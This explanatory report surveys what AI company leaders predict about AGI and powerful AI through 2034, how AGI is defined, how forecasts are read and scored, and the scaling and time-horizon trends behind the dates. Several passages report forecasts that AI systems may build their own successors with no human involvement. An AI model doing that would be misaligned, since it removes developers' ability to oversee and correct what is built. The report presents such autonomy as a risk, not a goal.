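# What AI companies predict for AI capability and deployment through 2034, and how their predictions have fared

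## What an industry prediction says and how to read one

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often predict in public what it will be able to do, and when. They give dates by which AI will match or overtake people, estimate its effects on jobs, economic growth and medicine, and announce how much they expect to build and sell. The best-known predictions come from the leaders of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; and xAI, Elon Musk's company. Many of these predictions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. Several of these leaders expect AGI before 2030.

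Some predictions commit the speaker to a date and a result that an outsider could check, but others that sound just as bold could never turn out false.

### Who makes the predictions

Chief executives' predictions get most of the press coverage. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk make many of theirs in interviews, on stage or in personal essays, and sometimes take them back. Altman said in a Forbes profile that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one".

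Senior scientists have tied their dates to narrower milestones. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, aimed for an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gives odds on what he calls minimal AGI. Companies hedge more in documents than on stage. OpenAI, for instance, wrote that it was "pretty confident" that AI systems would make significant discoveries from 2028 on, but that it could be wrong.

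Companies also make predictions to shareholders and the people who advise them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on an earnings call in August 2026 that AGI had already arrived for many tasks, according to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. He also predicted that some 40,000 human employees would work beside 400,000 or even 4 million digital ones. All of these speakers gain if others believe in fast progress, which is a reason for caution, but their predictions are still worth considering because the speakers see unreleased models before anyone outside does.

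### Forecasts, targets and other kinds of statement

A forecast is a statement of what the speaker thinks will happen. For example, Anthropic wrote that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast is in the 2025 edition of a yearly list of AI predictions that jessicata compiles on the forum LessWrong.

A probability states how confident the forecaster is. Legg gives minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. If 2028 passes without it, Legg will not have been wrong, because he thought that outcome equally likely. Only a series of such forecasts can show whether events a person gives a 50 percent chance happen about half the time.

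A target is a date a company works towards. Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI's goal was "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, meaning a system that carries out AI research on its own. A company can set a target it half expects to miss, so a missed target is weaker evidence of poor judgement than a failed forecast. News coverage tends not to distinguish the two. TechRadar promised "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028" in the headline of *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, although Altman had proposed defining the automated researcher instead of AGI.

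A conditional forecast applies only if its assumption holds. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, wrote in 2025 that AI would carry out month-long projects on its own by the end of the decade if the trend of the previous six years continued. A reader can accept that forecast and still expect the trend to break.

Some remarks are too vague to score, even in hindsight. Altman told Axios (2026) in September that "much, much, much more capable models" were coming soon. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported that he predicted at Amazon's cloud conference on 1 December that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027. TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) quoted him as calling the next generation of models "the smartest thing in the universe".

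### What the companies mean by AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Autonomous" excludes tools that need constant steering, and "work" includes plumbing as well as accounting unless the reader adds the word "cognitive". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which doesn't mention work.

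For years OpenAI also had a legal reason to define AGI, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) cites press reports that a 2023 agreement defined AGI as the point at which OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed to let an independent expert panel decide whether AGI had arrived. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison reads as the end of the clause.

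OpenAI has meanwhile moved towards describing AI progress as gradual. In the April 2026 statement *Our principles*, Altman (2026) asks society to come to terms with "each successive level of AI capability". Euronews (2026) compared this passage with the 2018 charter.

Anthropic avoids the term AGI and writes of "powerful AI", which it describes as a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in intellectual ability in most disciplines. The system could also use every digital interface available to a person, work independently on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and act on the physical world through an interface. A commenter on jessicata's list pointed out that this is a smaller claim than it sounds, because a system could do whatever a laureate does in a week and still never make a prize-winning discovery, which takes years.

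At Google DeepMind, Legg distinguishes minimal AGI, which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thought, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Superintelligence lies beyond that. Hassabis sets a test near the top of the human range, which is whether the system could have come up with relativity from what Einstein knew. The two men can therefore give dates for AGI that are years apart and still agree about the technology. Google researchers have also published a set of AGI levels, and *AGI Defined* reports that they rated the large multimodal models of 2023 "emerging AGI".

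Musk has gone straight to predicting "digital superintelligence", which he defines as AI smarter than any human at anything. "Superintelligence" more usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive domains.

Outside the companies, surveys of researchers often ask about "high-level machine intelligence", but that term is not defined consistently either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted and people checked, defines it in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task and in another as machines doing most professions as well as a typical human. The review also reports that in one large survey the median answer moved by 69 years when the question asked about "full automation of labor" instead.

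Suppose a company builds software that handles nearly everything an office worker does at a screen, about as well as the typical worker, but never produces an original scientific idea. The software would meet Legg's definition of minimal AGI but not Hassabis's definition of AGI, and it would still be some way from Anthropic's Nobel standard. It would also fall short of the definition in OpenAI's charter, because it only matches people when it has to outperform them, and because much paid work is physical. The company might still earn $100 billion from it.

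Whether current systems count as AGI also depends on the definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and divides that person's abilities into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025, scored 57 percent, and long-term memory was among the weakest areas across current systems. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, calls current AI "impressively general, but not yet AGI", while Huang is willing to call it AGI for many tasks.

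Critics suspect that definitions of AGI become easier to meet as the predicted date approaches. Legg has written that by AGI he means better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that this is easier to meet than the definition he and Legg had discussed in public a year earlier, and in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent* he calls the change moving the goalposts. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* makes the same complaint about businesses that promise AGI within a few quarters. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the psychologist Alison Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists in people or machines, which would mean that only predictions about particular tasks can be judged right or wrong.

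### Four things a prediction needs before anyone can grade it

A reader needs to know the system, the threshold, the date and the probability.

The system matters because the same model can score very differently depending on the software around it. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a test that drops an agent into unfamiliar games without telling it the rules or the goal. Nvidia used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30 percent by itself. According to 新智元, Nvidia left the model unchanged but added a memory that survives when the model's working text fills up, and a supervisor program that redirects the agent when it stops making progress. François Chollet, who created the test, replied that Nvidia had completed the public demonstration games, not the benchmark. Access also matters, because outsiders cannot inspect an internal system. Altman estimated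 in August that OpenAI would declare AGI "achieved internally" by December 2026, according to Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026).

The threshold in a prediction can be unclear. In March 2025, Amodei said AI would be writing 90 percent of the code within three to six months. Readers of jessicata's list disagreed about what he meant. Some thought he meant lines of code, the natural way to count. Others proposed code that large technology companies merge into their products, or code with economic value, since he had been talking about jobs.

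Industry predictions omit a specific date surprisingly often. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* predicts that AI research done by AI will set the pace of progress "within the next few years". OpenAI's *AI for human agency* expects AI to enable "double-digit GDP growth" but gives no year. Altman was more specific when he said that AGI would probably come during "this president's term", which ends on 20 January 2029.

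That "probably" is the weak part. It could mean 55 percent or 90, and each listener supplies a figure.

One example of a complete prediction is a bet that the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu made with a mathematician in 2025. Besiroglu bet that within five years AI would produce number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, at a computing cost of no more than $100,000 each. If he is right, he wins three times his stake, so the bet is attractive to anyone who puts the chance above 25 percent.

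### A worked example: "a few thousand days"

On 23 September 2024, Altman (2024) made what may be the field's most quoted prediction in *The Intelligence Age*: "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days". He added in the same sentence that it may take longer, but that he was confident of getting there. Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* quotes the sentence in full.

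Counting from the day of publication, 2,000 days end in March 2030, 3,000 days in December 2032, and 3,650 days (ten years of 365 days) in September 2034. Most people would accept any of these as "a few thousand" days. The technology writer M.G. Siegler sets the minimum at 3,000 but accepts any number below 10,000, which extends the range to February 2052.

The sentence does badly against the four requirements. It names no system, leaves superintelligence undefined, gives a date that spans years and gives its probability as "possible". If nothing has happened by the end of 2034, Altman can point to "it may take longer". He was firmer a year later. Fortune (2025) reported him saying he would be "very surprised" not to have extraordinarily capable models by 2030 that do things people cannot. That prediction has a date and expresses fair confidence, but its threshold is loose, since chess programs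 have for decades done things people cannot.

### Medians, most likely dates and probabilities

Forecasters report their beliefs in several ways, and one belief can produce headlines that seem to conflict. Imagine a forecaster who spreads the chance of AGI's arrival like this:

| Year of arrival | Chance in that period | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 42% |
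| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| 2031 to 2034 | 4% a year | 66% |
| After 2034, or never | 34% | 100% |

The single year she considers most likely for AGI is 2028. Her median is the end of 2030, when she thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. She gives a 30 percent chance that it arrives by the end of 2028 and a one-in-three chance that it won't have arrived by the end of 2034. From the same table, a newspaper could report that she expects AGI in 2028, that she expects it in 2030, or that she doubts it will arrive by the end of 2028.

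Long tails of this kind are common in forecasts about new technology, and they make the median later than the most likely year. *AI 2027* has 2027 in its title, but its forecast gave 2028 as a rough median for a superhuman coder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives 2031 as his median for AGI and says nobody would have a "right to be surprised" by 2028. He may not disagree at all with someone whose most likely year is 2028.

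Forecasters can also be predicting the dates of different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects the economy. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. In American factories, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after it was first adopted. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so that delay is a poor guide to how long AI's effects will take.

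### Two measures of progress

Many recent forecasts extend a trend in the *time horizon*, a measure that METR introduced in 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have an AI system attempt the same tasks. The system succeeds less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve on which the chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply success drops. The horizon is h, the task length at which the chance is one half. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which the chance on the same curve is 0.8. A system with an eight-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person eight hours, though it may finish them in minutes. When a company talks of AI working "for days", it is worth checking whether it means the AI's running time or the time a person would need.

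A combined capability index addresses another problem, that models outgrow their tests. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, after which they can't be used to distinguish strong models. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that uses all the available scores to estimate the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. Two models that have never been tested on the same benchmark can then be placed on one scale, provided that other models' scores link the benchmarks they took. The units are arbitrary and no score marks human level, so a rising index shows that models are improving but not how close they are to human level.

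### Why 2034

Between 2023 and 2025, company leaders often made predictions for the next five to ten years, and most of those periods will be over by the end of 2034. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that AI might conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains "within the next ten years", which means by 2033 (quoted in *Openai Ceo Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is A Few Thousand Days Away*). If the "few thousand days" in Altman's essay means ten years, that period ends in 2034. Only the longest predictions from 2025 extend past 2034, such as Hassabis's hope that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so.

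A fixed end date also guards against a predicted date that keeps moving back. Studies of older predictions found that forecasters tended to put AGI 15 to 25 years away no matter when they made the prediction, though Sarma and colleagues caution that the data were limited.

### The strongest systems in late 2026

Altman said at the Amazon conference that at the start of 2026 people used AI for some coding but seldom to build whole applications. By December, he said, they were doing that routinely, and models had taken on mathematical problems that few had expected them to attempt. OpenAI was also selling a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, for finding and fixing security flaws. In August Pachocki had said that Astra, then unreleased, was the automated research intern he had aimed for. These descriptions all come from OpenAI, which makes the models.

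## OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI: human-level AI by 2028

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predict the earliest dates for human-level AI, most of them between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. The table lists the predictions that were current at the start of December 2026.

| Speaker | Date of statement | Milestone | Predicted date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | August 2026 | An internal system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Forecast |
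| Sam Altman, OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target |
| OpenAI | 2025 | "More significant discoveries" by AI | 2028 and beyond | Forecast |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Forecast |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | June 2026 | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | Conditional forecast |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | An AI successor built without people | About 30% by 2027, roughly 60% by the end of 2028 | Probability |
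| Elon Musk, xAI | July 2026 | AI that exceeds the sum of human intelligence | About mid-2031 | Forecast |
| Elon Musk, xAI | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Already here | Declaration |

### OpenAI: AGI inside the company by the end of 2026

Altman gave OpenAI's earliest date in interviews for TIME's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (Heath, 2026). He said that before the end of 2026 OpenAI would have a system he would consider AGI. Mark Chen, who leads research at OpenAI, estimated that the company was about 80 percent of the way there. The Spanish-language news site Infobae, in a long account of the interviews, noted that Chen's figure is an internal estimate and that nobody has a scale for measuring it.

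The figure is odd. OpenAI was almost eleven years old in August 2026. If it had come 80 percent of the way to its goal in that time, it would have to make the remaining 20 percent of the progress in four months, at about eight times its average pace. Chen may expect such a speedup, since he and his colleagues think progress is accelerating. He may also have had a different goal in mind from Altman's.

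The forecast rested largely on Astra, a family of models that OpenAI had not yet released. In a demonstration that TIME watched, 16 AI agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem, worked on the parts and assembled a possible proof. In another, the system moved between computer programs faster than a person could, according to Altman. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said that Astra could take an idea for an experiment, implement it in OpenAI's code, run it and return the results. It could also do work on academic papers that might have taken a person about a week.

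Altman put most weight on invention. He told customers at a preview that he expected Astra to be the first model to invent new things "in a way that matters", and according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) he called this "a very AGI-like thing". His reasoning seems to be that a system that adds to human knowledge can do work people have not yet been able to delegate, rather than just speed up their work by recombining what they already know.

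Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had made a more technical case in April. Researchers had argued for years about whether models trained mainly on text could really understand how the world works, or whether AGI would need a different design. Brockman told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that OpenAI had "definitively answered that question" and that text models were "going to go to AGI". OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora, because it belonged to a different "branch of the tech tree" and the company lacked the computing power to pursue both. That decision shows that Brockman's confidence was sincere, but it is weak evidence that he is right, because a company short of chips also has a commercial reason to drop a costly product.

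### What would count as success

Taken literally, Altman's forecast is very easy to meet, because it requires only a system that he himself would consider AGI, and OpenAI need not release it. The company could announce such a system as late as 31 December, and no outsider could show that the claim was wrong. Altman has already declared AGI once and then retracted the claim.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is stricter. To show that a system outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI would have to do roughly the following:

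- Draw a sample of jobs that reflects what the economy pays for, and state whether physical work counts.
- Give the same assignments to the system and to people who do those jobs for a living.
- Have judges compare the results without knowing who or what produced them.
- Report how often a person had to step in, and what each assignment cost to run.

The system would have to outperform people in jobs that make up more than half the value of the sample. Proving theorems, however hard, would not be enough, because few people do it for a living.

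It is also unclear who would judge whether OpenAI has reached AGI. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025 is no longer an obvious choice, because the AGI clause behind it appears to have ended. Independent evaluators may partly replace the panel. In September Altman promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI, which would let them see internal models that the public cannot (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). But the proposal he was endorsing gives them a different job, which is to check safety practices, report incidents and help assess whether models behave as their developers intend (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Unless OpenAI also lets them assess whether its models are AGI and publish their findings, a declaration of AGI will rest on the company's word.

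OpenAI could also miss the date by choosing to slow down. Altman told Axios that the company would now be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety", where alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. According to Infobae, OpenAI had already paused work on a model it expected to bring one of its largest jumps in capability.

At Amazon's re:Invent conference on 1 December 2026, Altman said that progress had sped up that year and predicted that it would speed up again in 2027. He said that startups were doing in a weekend or an afternoon what would once have felt like years of work, and that future models would answer requests for very complicated engineering with "no problem". He gave no date for AGI in the remarks that Business Standard reported.

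OpenAI had by then released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in his newsletter, thezvi, that it was more intelligent than its predecessors but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he kept using an Anthropic model for most purposes. He is only one user, and OpenAI's best internal system may be well ahead of what it sells. Still, the charter's definition is about valuable work, and his experience suggests that a model can become more intelligent without becoming better at such work.

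### OpenAI's dates for 2028

OpenAI's target for March 2028, an automated AI researcher, is narrower than AGI and easier to picture. The company treats the "research intern" of 2026 as a step towards it, and has given itself about a year and a half to get from the intern to the researcher. Pachocki describes Astra as testing ideas it is given. A researcher also has to decide which ideas to test, notice when a result is too good to be true, and abandon unproductive work. Grading those decisions is harder than checking whether code runs, and their consequences may take months to appear.

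jessicata quotes OpenAI's expectation in 2025 that AI would be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and "more significant" ones in 2028 and beyond. By April 2026 Brockman was describing a physicist who had worked on a problem for some time and then gave it to an OpenAI model, which solved it in 12 hours. In December Mowshowitz discussed an OpenAI mathematics paper in which AI may have built new theory instead of only solving a problem that people had posed, although other readers disputed this because the paper may have failed to cite earlier work. If either example holds up, "very small" was too modest for 2026, and the forecast for 2028 looks cautious. The 2028 forecast is also hard to falsify because it has no end date.

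### Anthropic: a country of geniuses by 2027 or 2028

In March 2025, Anthropic wrote in a formal submission to the White House, which was gathering advice on AI policy, that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the same thing "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The phrase conveys number as well as ability, because a company that has trained one expert-level model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay, describes a hypothetical country of 50 million that appears in about 2027. Each member is "much more capable" than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman or technologist, which is a higher standard than the one in the submission. Fortune reported Amodei's view that such a country might be the most serious threat to national security in a century (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

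In 2025 Amodei said that the country of geniuses was "quite likely" within two to three years, meaning 2027 or 2028. In January 2026 he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it could also be "considerably further out". In June he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely to follow if the scaling laws that link computing power to capability held for "only a year or two longer".

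These dates have moved very little. Amodei has not pushed them back by a year for every year that passes, as a forecaster who always says "two years away" would. But the June essay gives a slightly later date than the 2025 submission. A year from June 2026 is mid-2027, which is after "early 2027". By his more recent estimate, then, Anthropic's official forecast will probably be somewhat too early.

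Amodei may have shortened his estimate again since June, though he has not given a new date. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. He attributed this to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and said it was "starting to happen across the industry". He did not consider it fully autonomous yet, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. In November, he added in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI was overtaking people "in domain after domain".

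According to Freedom Bunker's hostile write-up, *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei wrote in the same essay that AI cannot yet build its own successor without people but may be able to soon. In January he had thought this might be only one to two years away.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated the chance that an AI system would build its successor with no human involvement, The Decoder reported. He put it at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028.

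Clark's event, a model building its successor without people, might not happen even if models become capable of it. Amodei calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any AI company to allow this, and he wants a legal speed limit to prevent it. If he gets one, models may be able to build their successors by 2028 without any company letting them. Anyone who grades Clark's odds will have to decide whether the ability alone counts.

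Some of Anthropic's researchers have been more confident than its founders. In 2025 Sholto Douglas called it "near guaranteed" that models would be able to automate any white-collar job by 2027 or 2028, then used the same phrase for the end of the decade. He added that developers still had to bring in feedback from the real world. That is a substantial condition, because a model can't practise running a sales team thousands of times a day, as it can practise programming against automatic tests.

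### xAI: Musk's two answers

Musk made his most recent forecast with a timeframe in the summer of 2026, when he told The Economist that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *Billionaire Elon Musk Remarks That Saving Money Is 'Pointless'*. *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years* (Ingham, 2026) reported the forecast on 24 July, so the five years end in about the middle of 2031.

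Ingham's headline omits the words "sum of". Musk's later date is for a system that surpasses everybody put together, which is a much larger claim than surpassing any one person at every task. The lesser system would be AGI by most definitions and superintelligence by Musk's. In 2024, according to AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities*, Musk expected AI to overtake any individual by the end of 2025 and all of humanity within the following five years. The first date has passed, while the second has slipped by only about half a year.

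Musk now says that AI has reached the lower threshold. On 22 November 2026 he wrote on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived and welcomed his readers to the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI far surpasses people and accelerates technology by itself. In 2025 he had said that digital superintelligence would come that year or the next "for sure", so his announcement came less than six weeks before his deadline.

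Musk based his claim on a single result. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians have tried to prove since the nineteenth century. Musk called the proof a feat of superintelligence. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) noted that he named no model and offered no specific evidence when he declared superintelligence.

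Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied that we apparently have superintelligence but still no car that can drive itself in all conditions. He added that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. By Musk's own definition, LeCun has the stronger argument. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would show ability beyond any living mathematician in one part of one subject, and Alpöge worked on it too. Musk also seems to use "superintelligence" loosely. Later in November he endorsed a prediction that superintelligence and robots will vastly outperform people in every field, which implies that at least part of it has yet to arrive.

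### The argument behind the dates

Altman, Brockman and Amodei share an argument that they seldom set out in full. AI becomes more capable as developers use more computing power and better training methods, and AI has begun to do some of the research that produces those methods. Progress should therefore continue at its present rate or speed up, and either way AI will reach human level within a couple of years. Researchers have much better measurements for the early steps of this argument than for the later ones.

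**More computing power makes models better at prediction.** Language models first learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Researchers track how badly they do it with a number called the loss, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. Scaling laws describe how the loss falls as computing power *C* rises, and a common form is

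L(C) = E + k·C^(−α)

Here *E* is the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove, while *k* and α are constants that researchers estimate from training runs. If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the remaining removable part of the loss by about 11 percent. Halving the removable part would take about a million times the computing power.

This is the best-measured part of the case. Amodei says more than a decade of evidence supports the scaling laws, and in late 2026 OpenAI published the perplexity of its base models (models that have finished only this first stage of training) so that outsiders could follow progress. But the formula also shows that steady improvement requires multiplying computing power again and again, which costs more each time.

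**Models with a lower loss have tended to do better on tests of many kinds.** This pattern comes from observation, since the formula above predicts only the loss, and no equation converts a given loss into the ability to run an experiment or draft a contract. Amodei goes further than the formula when he describes the scaling laws as predicting an exponential rise in "general cognitive capabilities". He argues that behind the public's swings between excitement and disappointment there has been "a smooth, unyielding increase" in cognitive ability.

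The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood is more sceptical. In *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he comments that this makes scaling laws jagged in detail and smooth only from a distance. He compares it to the way people reinterpreted Moore's law, the rule that chips double in density every couple of years, so that it still held. His complaint is fair, because if believers can put any pause down to local jaggedness and wait for the next model, only a long stall would count against the trend. No such stall had occurred by December 2026, though, and Amodei could point to four years in which models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

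**Better training methods increase the effect of computing power.** They get the same result from fewer calculations, so forecasters multiply the growth in computing power by the gain from better methods and call the product "effective compute". Forethought, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs could still grow about 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as electricity supply. If methods kept improving in the same proportion as before, they would contribute another factor of 1,000. Together, these gains would multiply effective compute by ten million within a decade. With α at 0.05, as above, this would remove a little over half of the removable loss.

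Some methods improve models in ways that the loss does not capture. For example, developers now train reasoning models to work through a problem at length before they answer, and reward them when the answer is right. In 2023 Jessica Taylor, who compiles the LessWrong list, set a puzzle that language models could not solve, which was to write 20 words with a particular pattern of repeated words. She guessed that models would still fail at something close to it in 2025. Leading models now solve it on the first attempt, and she wrote that she had underestimated progress, "especially from reasoning models". Such improvements can be measured after they happen, but predicting that another will arrive on time is an extrapolation, because nobody knows when the next new method will be found.

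**AI now does part of the research.** The evidence for this is good, though most of it comes from the companies themselves. Freedom Bunker reported that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that his company was also seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

The share of the work that AI does doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. Suppose a research team spends half its time on programming and AI removes 80 percent of that half. A project that took ten weeks now takes six, so the team works about 1.7 times as fast. Even if AI did all the programming instantly, the team would work only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. For progress to speed up sharply, AI must also shorten the other slow parts of research, such as choosing what to test and waiting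 for large experiments to finish on a limited number of chips. OpenAI's target for 2028 and Clark's odds both concern whether AI will do this.

**The trend continues or becomes steeper.** The prediction depends mostly on this last step, which is almost entirely extrapolation. METR's time horizon is the easiest measure to extend. In January Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50 percent reliability. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, it reaches *H* hours after *d* × log₂(*H*/4) days. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expected in 2025 that *d* would be about 170 over the next two years. The table starts from four hours in late January 2026 and compares his figure with a faster rate and a slower one.

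| Length of task done half the time | Doubling every 120 days | Doubling every 170 days | Doubling every 210 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two working weeks (80 hours) | Mid-2027 | Early 2028 | Mid-2028 |
| One working month (167 hours) | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Early 2029 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | Early 2029 | Early 2030 | Early 2031 |

METR has measured longer horizons in newer models since January, which would bring these dates forward. Anthropic's dates follow almost directly from the table, because powerful AI has to be able to work on its own for weeks, and at all three rates the horizon reaches two weeks by mid-2028. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours used similar reasoning in 2025 when it wrote that AI models could complete projects of several weeks by 2028.

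The dates depend on how long a task AGI must be able to complete, and how reliably. If it must be able to carry out a year-long project, the same data give a date between 2029 and 2031. Requiring it to succeed nine times out of ten, as an employer might, makes the date later still. The dates also depend on METR's reliance on software tasks, because AI companies have concentrated their efforts on software and it is easy to check whether an answer works.

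The curve also doesn't show what length of task would count as human level. It measures the length of tasks that someone has already defined, with a known way to check the result. A system would have to do more than that to meet Anthropic's Nobel standard or the definition in OpenAI's charter. Amodei and Altman believe the other abilities will come as horizons lengthen, because general ability has so far risen with scale. That is reasonable given the record since 2022, but no one has measured how long a horizon a system would need to meet either definition.

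## Google DeepMind: from a decade to two or three years

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, used to give later dates for AGI than his rivals at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. In March 2025 he thought it was five to ten years away. By October 2026 he was saying two to three years, or late 2028 or 2029. His co-founder Shane Legg kept almost the same forecast for more than a decade and raised it only in November 2026.

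### Hassabis's dates in order

In March 2025 Hassabis told journalists at DeepMind's London offices that AGI would begin to emerge over the next five to ten years. He said much research remained, according to StartupCafe's *Director general Google DeepMind*, a Romanian report relaying CNBC's coverage. He gave Axios the same range in December. RTVI's *В Google предсказали появление сверхразумного ИИ в ближайшие 10 лет*, a Russian summary of that interview, adds that he expected AGI to require one or two more breakthroughs as large as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program.

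In January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that AGI was "5 to 10 years away". He also appeared on stage there with Dario Amodei, and the moderator reminded him that a year earlier, in Paris, he had given a 50 percent chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He said he was "still on the same kind of timeline", according to the Forum's transcript. The two answers don't quite match, because five years from January 2026 is January 2031, just after the decade ends.

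A few months later, at Stanford, Hassabis said "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) compared this with the longer estimate Hassabis gave at Davos in January, and sided with the Davos estimate.

WSJ Magazine published Hassabis's shortest estimate in a profile on 21 October 2026, quoting him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer". Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reports that the profile gave his earlier estimate from 2026 as three to five years, but that other outlets cite longer ones, so exactly how his estimate changed is disputed. Three to five years from the middle of 2026 is almost the same window he gave at Stanford, so the profile was probably comparing his new estimate with that one and not with January's.

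| Date of statement | What he said | Implied window | Middle of the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Paris | 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by the end of 2030 | – |
| March 2025 | 5 to 10 years | March 2030 to March 2035 | September 2032 |
| December 2025 | 5 to 10 years | December 2030 to December 2035 | June 2033 |
| January 2026, Davos | 5 to 10 years | January 2031 to January 2036 | July 2033 |
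| Mid-2026, Stanford | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 | Mid-2030 |
| October 2026 | 2 to 3 years | October 2028 to October 2029 | April 2029 |

Between March 2025 and January 2026, he kept predicting the same number of years until arrival, so the predicted date moved ten months later. Between January and October 2026, the middle of his range fell from 7.5 years away to 2.5. Nine months of that five-year drop came from the passage of time. The rest came from a change of mind, which moved the predicted date four years and three months earlier.

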